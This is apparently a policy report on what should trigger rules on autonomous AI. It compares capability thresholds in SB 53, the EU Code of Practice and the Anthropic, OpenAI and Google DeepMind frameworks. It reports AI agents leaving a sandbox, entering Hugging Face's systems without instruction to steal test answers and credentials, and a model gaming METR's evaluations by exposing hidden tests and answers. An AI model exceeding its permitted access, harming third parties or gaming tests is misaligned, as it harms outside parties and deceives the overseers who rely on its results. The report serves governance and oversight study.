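# What should trigger rules on autonomous AI: capability thresholds, observed events or realized harm

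## What are the three kinds of trigger, and what do they set off?

Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI system causes serious harm by acting without or against human direction, or by speeding up AI research until humans can no longer oversee it. For example, an AI agent might break into another company's computers, without being told to, because this helps with its assigned task. Or a laboratory's models might do so much of the work on their successors that the staff can no longer follow it. Many writers instead use the term "loss of control", meaning roughly that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop a system. But Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no agreed definition. Some definitions include lapses from which people can recover, while others include only those with no clear way to recover.

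Governments and companies have nonetheless begun to write rules about this risk. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law. The bills in Congress have not yet become law, according to Tam's law-firm survey, *United States*. The European Union has its AI Act, and the largest developers have their own safety policies.

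Many of the duties in these texts begin only when somebody establishes a particular fact, called the trigger. Rule-writers can choose from three kinds. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as being able to automate AI research, and the duty begins when a model reaches that level, even if the model has never used the ability. An observed event is something people have recorded a model doing, such as evading its developer's monitoring, even if no damage followed. Realized harm is death, injury, property damage or other loss that has already happened. A duty triggered by harm begins too late to protect the people already harmed, but one triggered by ability alone may begin years before it is needed or turn out to be unnecessary.

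### Trigger and coverage

A rule must also specify whom it binds, which is easy to confuse with its trigger because both are often numerical thresholds. SB 53, for instance, requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, according to Fortune (2026). Other rules use computing power. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites two such rules. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

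The paper reasonably calls training compute a proxy for capability, and crossing a compute threshold triggers some duties. But revenue and compute only identify the developers and models worth watching. A regulator who knows that a model took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train still does not know whether it can copy itself or has ever tried to.

*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, summarizes a draft federal bill that the AI developer Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The bill largely separates the test for which developers are covered from the trigger for its strongest measure. Under the framework behind the bill, a developer of very large models would be covered if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. As the strongest measure, the Department of Commerce could ask a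 federal judge to halt a model if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

### The intrusion of July 2026

The running example from here on is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had turned down the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and it ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. The models found a way out. OpenAI (2026) reported that they then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into its systems to get the answers, which no human had told them to do.

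Hugging Face detected the intruders, shut them out and went public on July 16 without knowing whose model was involved. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19. Its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI announced the connection on July 21.

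OpenAI's fuller account of August 26, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), named an internal research model as the main driver and said another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis that day, limited at OpenAI's request to the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems on their own from start to finish.

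### From ability to harm

*SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking in AI models, names two conditions for loss of control: strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. Propensity means how likely a model is to behave in a certain way when it is able to. Stix and colleagues add the model's deployment setting, the resources it can reach (which they call affordances) and its permissions. Together, these make up its opportunity. When a model has the capability, propensity and opportunity, an event can follow, which may or may not end in harm.

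| Link in the chain | In the July 2026 intrusion | Trigger that sits here |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The models could find and combine unknown software flaws | Capability threshold |
| Propensity | They persisted with tasks they could not solve, and turned to cheating | None of the three |
| Opportunity | Reduced safeguards, and an internal service with a route to the internet | None of the three |
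| Event | They left the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face | Observed event |
| Harm | Intruders reached private data and credentials, and Hugging Face had to rebuild part of its systems | Realized harm |

Not all researchers draw the chain this way. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control as emerging only when a misaligned motive, a harm-enabling capability and the evasion of monitoring are present together. Evasion takes the place that opportunity has here. For writing rules, it seems better to keep opportunity, because a developer can change a model's permissions in an afternoon, and evasion is already an event once someone has recorded it.

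Propensity is the hardest link to establish from outside. OpenAI's evidence about it came from reviewing its own records after the incident, and measuring what the models could do would not have revealed it. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the intrusion came from those 198. The company also found that a training run had reinforced similar kinds of cheating, which it thinks may have contributed.

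The three triggers therefore give different evidence about a model. A model can meet a capability threshold and never do anything wrong. An observed event shows that a model had the ability, propensity and opportunity to do something wrong at least once. Harm also shows that any safeguards were not enough to prevent it. The amount of harm depends partly on what other people do. The damage at Hugging Face, for example, would presumably have been larger if the company's own detection had been slower.

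Existing rules include all three kinds of trigger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses capability thresholds, tying stronger security and deployment controls to what a model can do. SB 53 has an observed-event trigger, under which a developer may have to report that a model used deception to get around its controls, even if nobody was hurt. The same law has a realized-harm trigger for cases where loss of control over a model results in injury.

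A threshold based on expected harm relies on a forecast, so a developer can reach it before anything has happened. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the companies' rules on cyberattacks and finds that Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the additional harm expected from a model, whereas OpenAI's depends on the model's abilities, so the same model can cross OpenAI's "High" line without crossing Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's threshold and the "foreseeable risk" in Anthropic's draft bill both belong at the early end of the chain, even though they resemble harm triggers.

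Researchers and regulators can mean different things by "incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near harm as well as harm, while recent regulation tends toward narrower categories tied to harm.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) probably offers the closest parallel to this three-way split in the legal literature. It sorts prohibitions by whether they target what a system can do, how people use it or what results. According to the paper, a ban on a capability implies testing in advance, a ban on a use implies policing conduct, and a ban on an outcome implies incident reporting and liability. The middle categories don't match exactly, because a use prohibition covers the application people choose for a system, while an observed event is something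 the system did, possibly against everyone's wishes.

### What a trigger sets off

The lightest duty is to report. Under SB 53, a developer generally has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. "Critical safety incident" is the term in the California, New York and Illinois laws for the events a frontier developer must report. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

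The July intrusion was treated differently under the two laws. A California official said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI notified the European authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that European law made the incident reportable.

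A duty to assess makes the developer examine a risk and write down what it finds. This duty can apply on a schedule, without any of the three triggers. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers in California must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the state emergency office's page for the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

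Company policies require added safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning tighter security around the model or tighter limits on its use. A pause goes further, requiring the developer to stop training, testing or offering the model. OpenAI chose to delay some of its training and model releases after the intrusion. American lawmakers have so far only proposed making pauses mandatory. In November 2026 a panel advising California's governor recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also wanted to cut the 15-day reporting window to 48 hours.

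A company may also have to pay, either for breaking a rule or for causing harm. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. These penalties are for failing to comply with the Act, so a company could owe one even if its models had hurt nobody. Payment for harm is at issue in the lawsuit that California's attorney general brought against OpenAI the same week as the panel's recommendations, seeking to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

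Some of these duties do more harm than others when triggered by mistake. A needless report takes some staff time, but a needless pause can delay a company's main product for weeks.

### Three yardsticks

Lead time is the time between when a trigger is met and the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before June 27. On that date, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue. If unapproved internet access had been a trigger, and the team that saw it had been obliged to act, OpenAI would have had roughly six weeks of lead time before July 11. A trigger based on harm to Hugging Face would have given no lead time to protect Hugging Face, though it might still have protected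 the next target.

Detection lag, the time between an event and its discovery by someone who must act on it, reduces the lead time a trigger offers. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to its own agents.

An early trigger gives more lead time but usually has to rest on thinner evidence, so it matters how reliable that evidence is. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who respond too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious risks.

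Verifiability is whether an outsider with the evidence could confirm the finding. For example, someone with the log of more than 17,000 events that Hugging Face analyzed could check that an intrusion took place and which credentials it touched. Whether a company shares such a log is a separate problem of access.

Openness to dispute is whether informed parties with the same evidence could still disagree. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, ask whether OpenAI's agents deceived OpenAI. The agents got around restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. That may have been deception, or the agents may just have used every means they could find. Some of the doubt in July came from missing facts, such as whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and better records could remove it. Records would not resolve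 the rest, which concerns what "deception" means when applied to a model.

Harm triggers can also be unclear. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) regard SB 53's figures (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage) as clear trigger points. But they object that the EU AI Act's "serious harm to a person's health" assumes a measure of seriousness that developers do not have.

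## What counts as a dangerous level of autonomous capability?

A capability threshold must specify an ability, a baseline to judge it against, and a duty that applies when a model meets the threshold. Lawmakers have left most of this to developers. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act sets a level of autonomy at which a model counts as dangerous. Companies set the existing levels in their own policies, which the law regulates indirectly.

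The companies have concentrated on the ability to do AI research, which could lead to harm without causing any directly. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI warns that this ability could make new capabilities and risks appear faster than its oversight can find and deal with them. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic adds that faster AI research could bring on every other threat it tracks. It also considers research skill easier to assess than skill in fields such as energy or robotics.

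Self-copying has become less important in these policies. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, made "autonomous replication and adaptation" a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and preparation. The company had concluded that the level of replication it first had in mind did not call for the stronger safeguards.

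### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough to stop thieves without state backing. It also had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level.

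The baseline here was a new researcher's job, which is useful because people at the company know what that job involves. The word "fully" is harder to apply, because a model might write code faster than any new hire and still lose track of a project after a few days. Reasonable colleagues could disagree about whether such a model had fully automated the job.

The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, used a rate instead. It applied if the "effective training compute" of the world's most capable model grew in one year by as much as it had grown in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains from better methods. Anthropic put the average growth at about 35 times a year, by multiplying three estimates:

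- 4.2 times a year from more computing power
- 2.8 times from more efficient algorithms
- 3 times from improvements made after the main training run

Compressing two such years into one would mean growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000 times. This threshold is imprecise because the last of the three estimates was informal. If that estimate should have been 2 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to about 550 times.

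Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it. For weaker models, it was enough to show that the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

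Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the entry-level researcher threshold. It had a single threshold for AI research, which a model would reach when Anthropic determined that the model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. This was close to the old AI R&D-5 threshold, but without its arithmetic.

The change made it easier for Anthropic to conclude that a model was below the threshold, since doubling the pace of AI progress is much harder than replacing a junior colleague. It also made it harder to show that a model had crossed the threshold, because the text no longer specified how to measure progress. The burden of proof seems to have shifted too, since the duties under version 3.0 begin when Anthropic decides that a model has reached a threshold, whereas under version 2.2 they began when it failed to rule that out.

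Version 3.0 keeps part of the old lower threshold in a separate entry for AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting, catastrophic consequences. The entry covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. This threshold therefore depends on where a model is used as well as what it can do. Deploying a model within a company's training systems could put it over the threshold without any change to the model.

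#### The clarification and the July revision

Readers soon found an ambiguity in the version 3.0 wording. Doubling the rate of progress could mean that AI systems improve twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done, and the second doesn't necessarily produce the first. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective April 2, specifies that it means the improvement of AI systems.

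Version 3.1 also created two ways to reach the threshold. The first was for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second was a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, to at least double the rate Anthropic would expect if AI had made no significant contribution to the research. It also had to be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounted for much of the doubling.

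Anthropic described the update as minor. The replacement route makes the threshold easier to picture, but the new baseline for the acceleration route is harder to establish than the old one, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have improved in 2026 without AI tools. People can at least debate the old baseline, the record from 2018 to 2024, using shared data.

Version 3.4, effective from July 8, appears to be the latest. It requires progress at double both the rate expected without AI's help and the fastest rate Anthropic has seen sustained without that help over at least three generations of models.

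Suppose, using invented figures, that AI improved ninefold a year at its fastest and would by now have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools are keeping it at ninefold. Two years at the threefold rate also produce a ninefold improvement, so the current pace is double the version 3.1 baseline, even though an observer would have seen no change. Under version 3.4, AI would have to improve 81-fold in a year, as much as in two years at the ninefold rate.

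Anthropic made the change to account for cases where AI tools are only making up for a slowdown from other causes. In those cases, it argued, the trend may continue instead of accelerating. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing pace. It concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

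The second baseline makes the threshold easier to check, because it refers to something that happened, but also harder to reach. If models did nine-tenths of Anthropic's research while progress stayed steady, neither route would apply and only the sabotage threshold could cover the case, even though staff might understand much less of what was going on.

#### What follows from crossing it

The duties have changed more than the wording. Under version 2.2, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and AI R&D-5 required at least enough security to stop theft by a state. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

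Under the recommendations for this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that even its chief executive could not misuse them to cause one. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally. Its own plans include ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development work, and regular tests of how its models behave.

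Two firmer duties depend on the threshold. If an Anthropic risk report covers a model that has crossed it, and the public version leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see the full text and comment publicly. Anthropic must also delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all the competitors with comparable models have strong protections and its own are weaker.

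Anthropic makes a serious argument for this arrangement, which is that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But under this arrangement, the same finding about a model can lead to a halt one year and not the next, depending on what other companies are doing.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. When a model reaches this level, OpenAI must tighten security. OpenAI treats the level as an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the larger safety investments it will need later.

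OpenAI's High threshold is a different test from AI R&D-4, Anthropic's old entry-level researcher threshold. A model can be an excellent assistant long before anyone could leave it to do a job unattended, so it could plausibly have reached High while staying below AI R&D-4. The baseline for High is also awkward, because OpenAI has to compare its researchers now with the same people in 2024, when they were working on different problems with less computing power.

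OpenAI defines "Critical" capability as fully automated AI research, and a model can meet that definition in either of two ways. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. A model meets the lagging indicator if it causes a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks). The pace must hold for several months.

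The leading indicator could give a warning before research speeds up at all, but the framework sets no test for "superhuman". The lagging indicator is more concrete, because outsiders with the records could count the weeks per generation, although they might still disagree about what counts as a generation. It would also come late: at four weeks per generation, about three more generations of models would appear during a three-month wait to see whether the pace held.

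OpenAI also sets a higher threshold for acceleration than Anthropic, requiring a fivefold speed-up rather than a doubling. A developer improving its models at three times the earlier pace might have crossed Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's.

OpenAI's Critical level triggers the strictest duty in any of these policies. The company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The High level only affects how OpenAI protects the model, so a dispute over whether a model is Critical would matter far more than one over whether it is High. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other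 company.

#### Replication and long-range autonomy

OpenAI classes autonomous replication as a "Research Category", below the "Tracked Categories" that it measures before each major release. A tracked capability must carry a risk that meets five criteria. For example, the risk must be measurable, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI studies replication, but its account of the danger is not yet mature enough for tracking.

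OpenAI's definition of replication is broad, covering a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm. But OpenAI sets no High or Critical level for replication, and its listed response is to make it a Tracked Category. If a model learned to copy itself across the internet, OpenAI's first response to that ability alone would therefore be to amend its policy.

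Another Research Category, "Long-range autonomy," comes closer to what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. It covers the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a severe threat such as a major cyberattack. However, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the intrusion caused far less harm than that. A model's success in a small break-in is evidence about this ability but doesn't settle whether the model has it.

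OpenAI did anticipate the escape in the framework's section on cybersecurity, warning that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. The framework therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity. The hacking threshold thus best fitted the July incident, and the self-improvement levels had little bearing on it.

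#### The announced rewrite

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Constantin reported that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI no longer thought it fitted the systems it was building (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

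No new version of OpenAI's framework seems to have come out by the start of December 2026. OpenAI was still applying the existing one on September 1, when it classed its Astra model as Critical, according to its *Path to Astra*. Astra was its first model at this level, and it was classed as Critical for cybersecurity, not self-improvement.

In August, OpenAI began requiring a new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This capability threshold uses an existing model as its baseline. It is simple to apply to a model that is clearly stronger or weaker than Sol, but it does not specify which abilities count, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

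OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. These reviews apply whether or not anyone has declared that the model meets a threshold. OpenAI also now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Such rules avoid some arguments about whether a model is dangerous enough to need them, but they also slow down work on models that are not.

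OpenAI's leaders have also proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of December 1. They want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The main test would be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other tests.

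A common scale would improve on each company's private baseline. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports. Those gains matter a great deal for autonomy. The proposal also leaves open how to enforce the limits.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Two of those in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* concern machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

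The acceleration level describes something that has already happened, so it is a lagging indicator in OpenAI's sense. The automation level describes what a model could do, so Google could in principle find that a model has reached it before putting the model to work. It is harder to meet than Anthropic's old entry-level researcher test and probably easier than Anthropic's test of replacing its entire research staff. "Any team" is a strict condition, though, because a single team whose work a model can't automate would keep the model below the level.

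When a model reaches these levels, the framework calls for tighter security around its weights and for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The safety case applies to large-scale use inside Google as well as to public release. Covering internal use matters because a model could speed up research for months before any customer sees it.

Google DeepMind has two further levels for misalignment, which it describes as exploratory. They concern "instrumental reasoning", a model's ability to work out what would serve a goal, including a hidden one. At level 1, a model can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that, without added protections, Google DeepMind cannot rule out that the model could seriously undermine human control. The company suggests automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning as a protection. At level 2, the company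 cannot rule this out even with such monitoring, and the remedy still needs research.

Google DeepMind defines these levels by what it cannot rule out, much as Anthropic's version 2.2 did. This wording favors caution because doubt counts toward the threshold. It also makes the threshold easier to meet by accident, since a model could reach level 1 because it had become better at deception or because the company's tests were poor.

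### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a step toward common rules. It is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires every signatory with a model posing systemic risk to assess four risks, including loss of control. The Code lists self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power-seeking among the possible sources of loss of control.

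For each of the four risks, the developer must define its own measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It may also include propensities or estimates of risk in the definitions. At least one tier must be above the level the model has already reached. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

The Code thus regulates the form of a threshold and lets the company set the level. Some existing thresholds would need revision to comply. For example, OpenAI's Research Category for replication has no tier, and "superhuman" is hard to call measurable unless a test is specified.

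The duty is clearer than in the company policies. A signatory must decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and may proceed with development, release and use only if it is. Otherwise it must take appropriate measures, such as restricting or withdrawing the model. The decision is the signatory's own, but it must give its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office, which can question that reasoning.

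### How SB 53 gives company thresholds legal weight

California also lets developers set the thresholds. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models capable of posing a catastrophic risk, how it responds to the results of those assessments, and how it handles the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use.

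The attorney general can seek a civil penalty when a developer fails to follow its own framework. A voluntary promise can therefore become a legal duty once the developer publishes it in that framework.

The developer can change the rule, however. SB 53 requires it to review the rule at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not require the new threshold to be as strict as the old one. A breach is also clearer when a company has committed to a precise number than when it has promised to use good judgment. The penalty may therefore encourage vague thresholds, unless customers, employees or regulators press for precise ones.

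Enforcement also depends on which document a company files under the law. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense of threats on the scale of human extinction or the destabilization of global systems, and that it addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. Breaching the policy's threshold for AI research in version 3.4 would therefore not automatically breach the framework that California can enforce.

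OpenAI's bar for harm is also higher than the law's. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 from a single incident. A capability threshold written for OpenAI's purposes could therefore miss models that the law is meant to cover.

The table compares the main thresholds. How a developer measures a model against them and whether a company has honored its own thresholds are separate questions.

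| Text | Ability | Baseline | Duty | Who declares it met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4: AI research | Replace all research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | Current staff, at up to five times the cost; or progress without significant AI help, both expected and past | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports; delay in some competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
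| Anthropic, version 3.4: sabotage | Moderate autonomy and subterfuge in a heavily trusted system | None stated | Report on abilities, propensities, monitoring and risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI: High self-improvement | Equal a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | Tighter security | Safety Advisory Group; leadership has the final decision on safeguards |
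| OpenAI: Critical self-improvement | Superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Pace of progress in 2024 | Halt development until Critical safeguards are specified | Safety Advisory Group; leadership has the final decision on safeguards |
| OpenAI: replication | Survive, copy itself and resist shutdown, causing severe harm | None stated | Make it a Tracked Category | Safety Advisory Group recommends the change |
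| Google DeepMind: AI research | Substantially speed up AI progress, or automate any AI research team | Historical rates; comparable cost | Tighter security and a safety case | Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind: misalignment | Enough awareness and stealth to undermine control | Basic oversight, then monitoring of reasoning | Automated monitoring, then measures still under research | Google DeepMind |
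| EU Code of Practice | Developer's own tiers for loss of control | Developer's choice, but measurable | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | The developer, answering to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | Developer's own thresholds for catastrophic risk | Developer's choice | Publish the framework and follow it | The developer; the attorney general can pursue breaches |

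## How can anyone tell that a model has crossed a capability threshold?

Nobody can directly observe whether a model is able to automate AI research or copy itself across the internet, so evaluators test it on smaller tasks. They choose the tasks, try to get the model's best work, score it, and infer from the scores what the model could do outside the test. Somebody then declares whether the model has met the threshold. An error at any of these steps carries through to the declaration.

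### From test tasks to a finding

Evaluators need tasks they can run many times and mark consistently, which rules out most of what a research team does in a year, so they use proxies. CORE-Bench, for example, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test 15 months later, scoring too high for the test to distinguish between them. But reproducing a study is much easier than deciding which study is worth doing. Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, also finds existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring the automation of AI research.

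Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can in a test. Evaluators connect the model to tools and give it time and computing power. If they choose poor tools or stop early, the model looks weaker than it is. In September, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with access for 10 business days, and called the evaluation preliminary. Anthropic's staff, who use such models every day for months, may well find abilities that a test that short would miss.

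A program can often score a model's code by checking whether it works, but the model can sometimes pass the check without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected answer in the test files.

The largest inference is from a test score to an ability. None of the companies' current thresholds for AI research is a test score, so evaluators have to judge how scores relate to the thresholds. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. From this and its earlier work on GPT-5, METR concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement for automated research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself outside its developer's control.

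Anthropic reasoned similarly in July 2026. It found that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to the earlier Claude Mythos 5 at AI research and was not close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. Comparing a new model with a familiar one is sensible when the new one is only slightly stronger, but any error in the assessment of the earlier model carries over.

Finally, someone has to decide whether the model meets the threshold as written. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the three GPT-5.6 models at High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but below High for AI self-improvement. Outside evaluators sometimes don't make this judgment. METR noted that its work on Opus 5.5 was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold".

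### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR has a suite of software tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and an estimate of how long each task takes a skilled person. It runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. In simplified form:

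P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A horizon of 11 hours therefore means that the model fails half the time on tasks that take a person 11 hours, so the horizon is not how long the model can be left to work alone.

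In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks later. To help METR draw out those capabilities, OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its own agent software, access to the model's raw written reasoning, and both the final model and a "railfree" version.

METR had trouble scoring Sol because it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

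| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment depends on an assumption about whether Sol could have solved the task by permitted means. Marking the attempt as a failure assumes it could not. This may understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without one. Marking the attempt as a success measures how well the model gets past the checker, which is a real skill but a different one from solving the task.

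Leaving out the attempts in which models cheated can skew the results, because models probably cheat more on tasks they find hard. OpenAI saw signs of this in July, when nearly all the tasks its agents discussed with each other were ones its models had never solved. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

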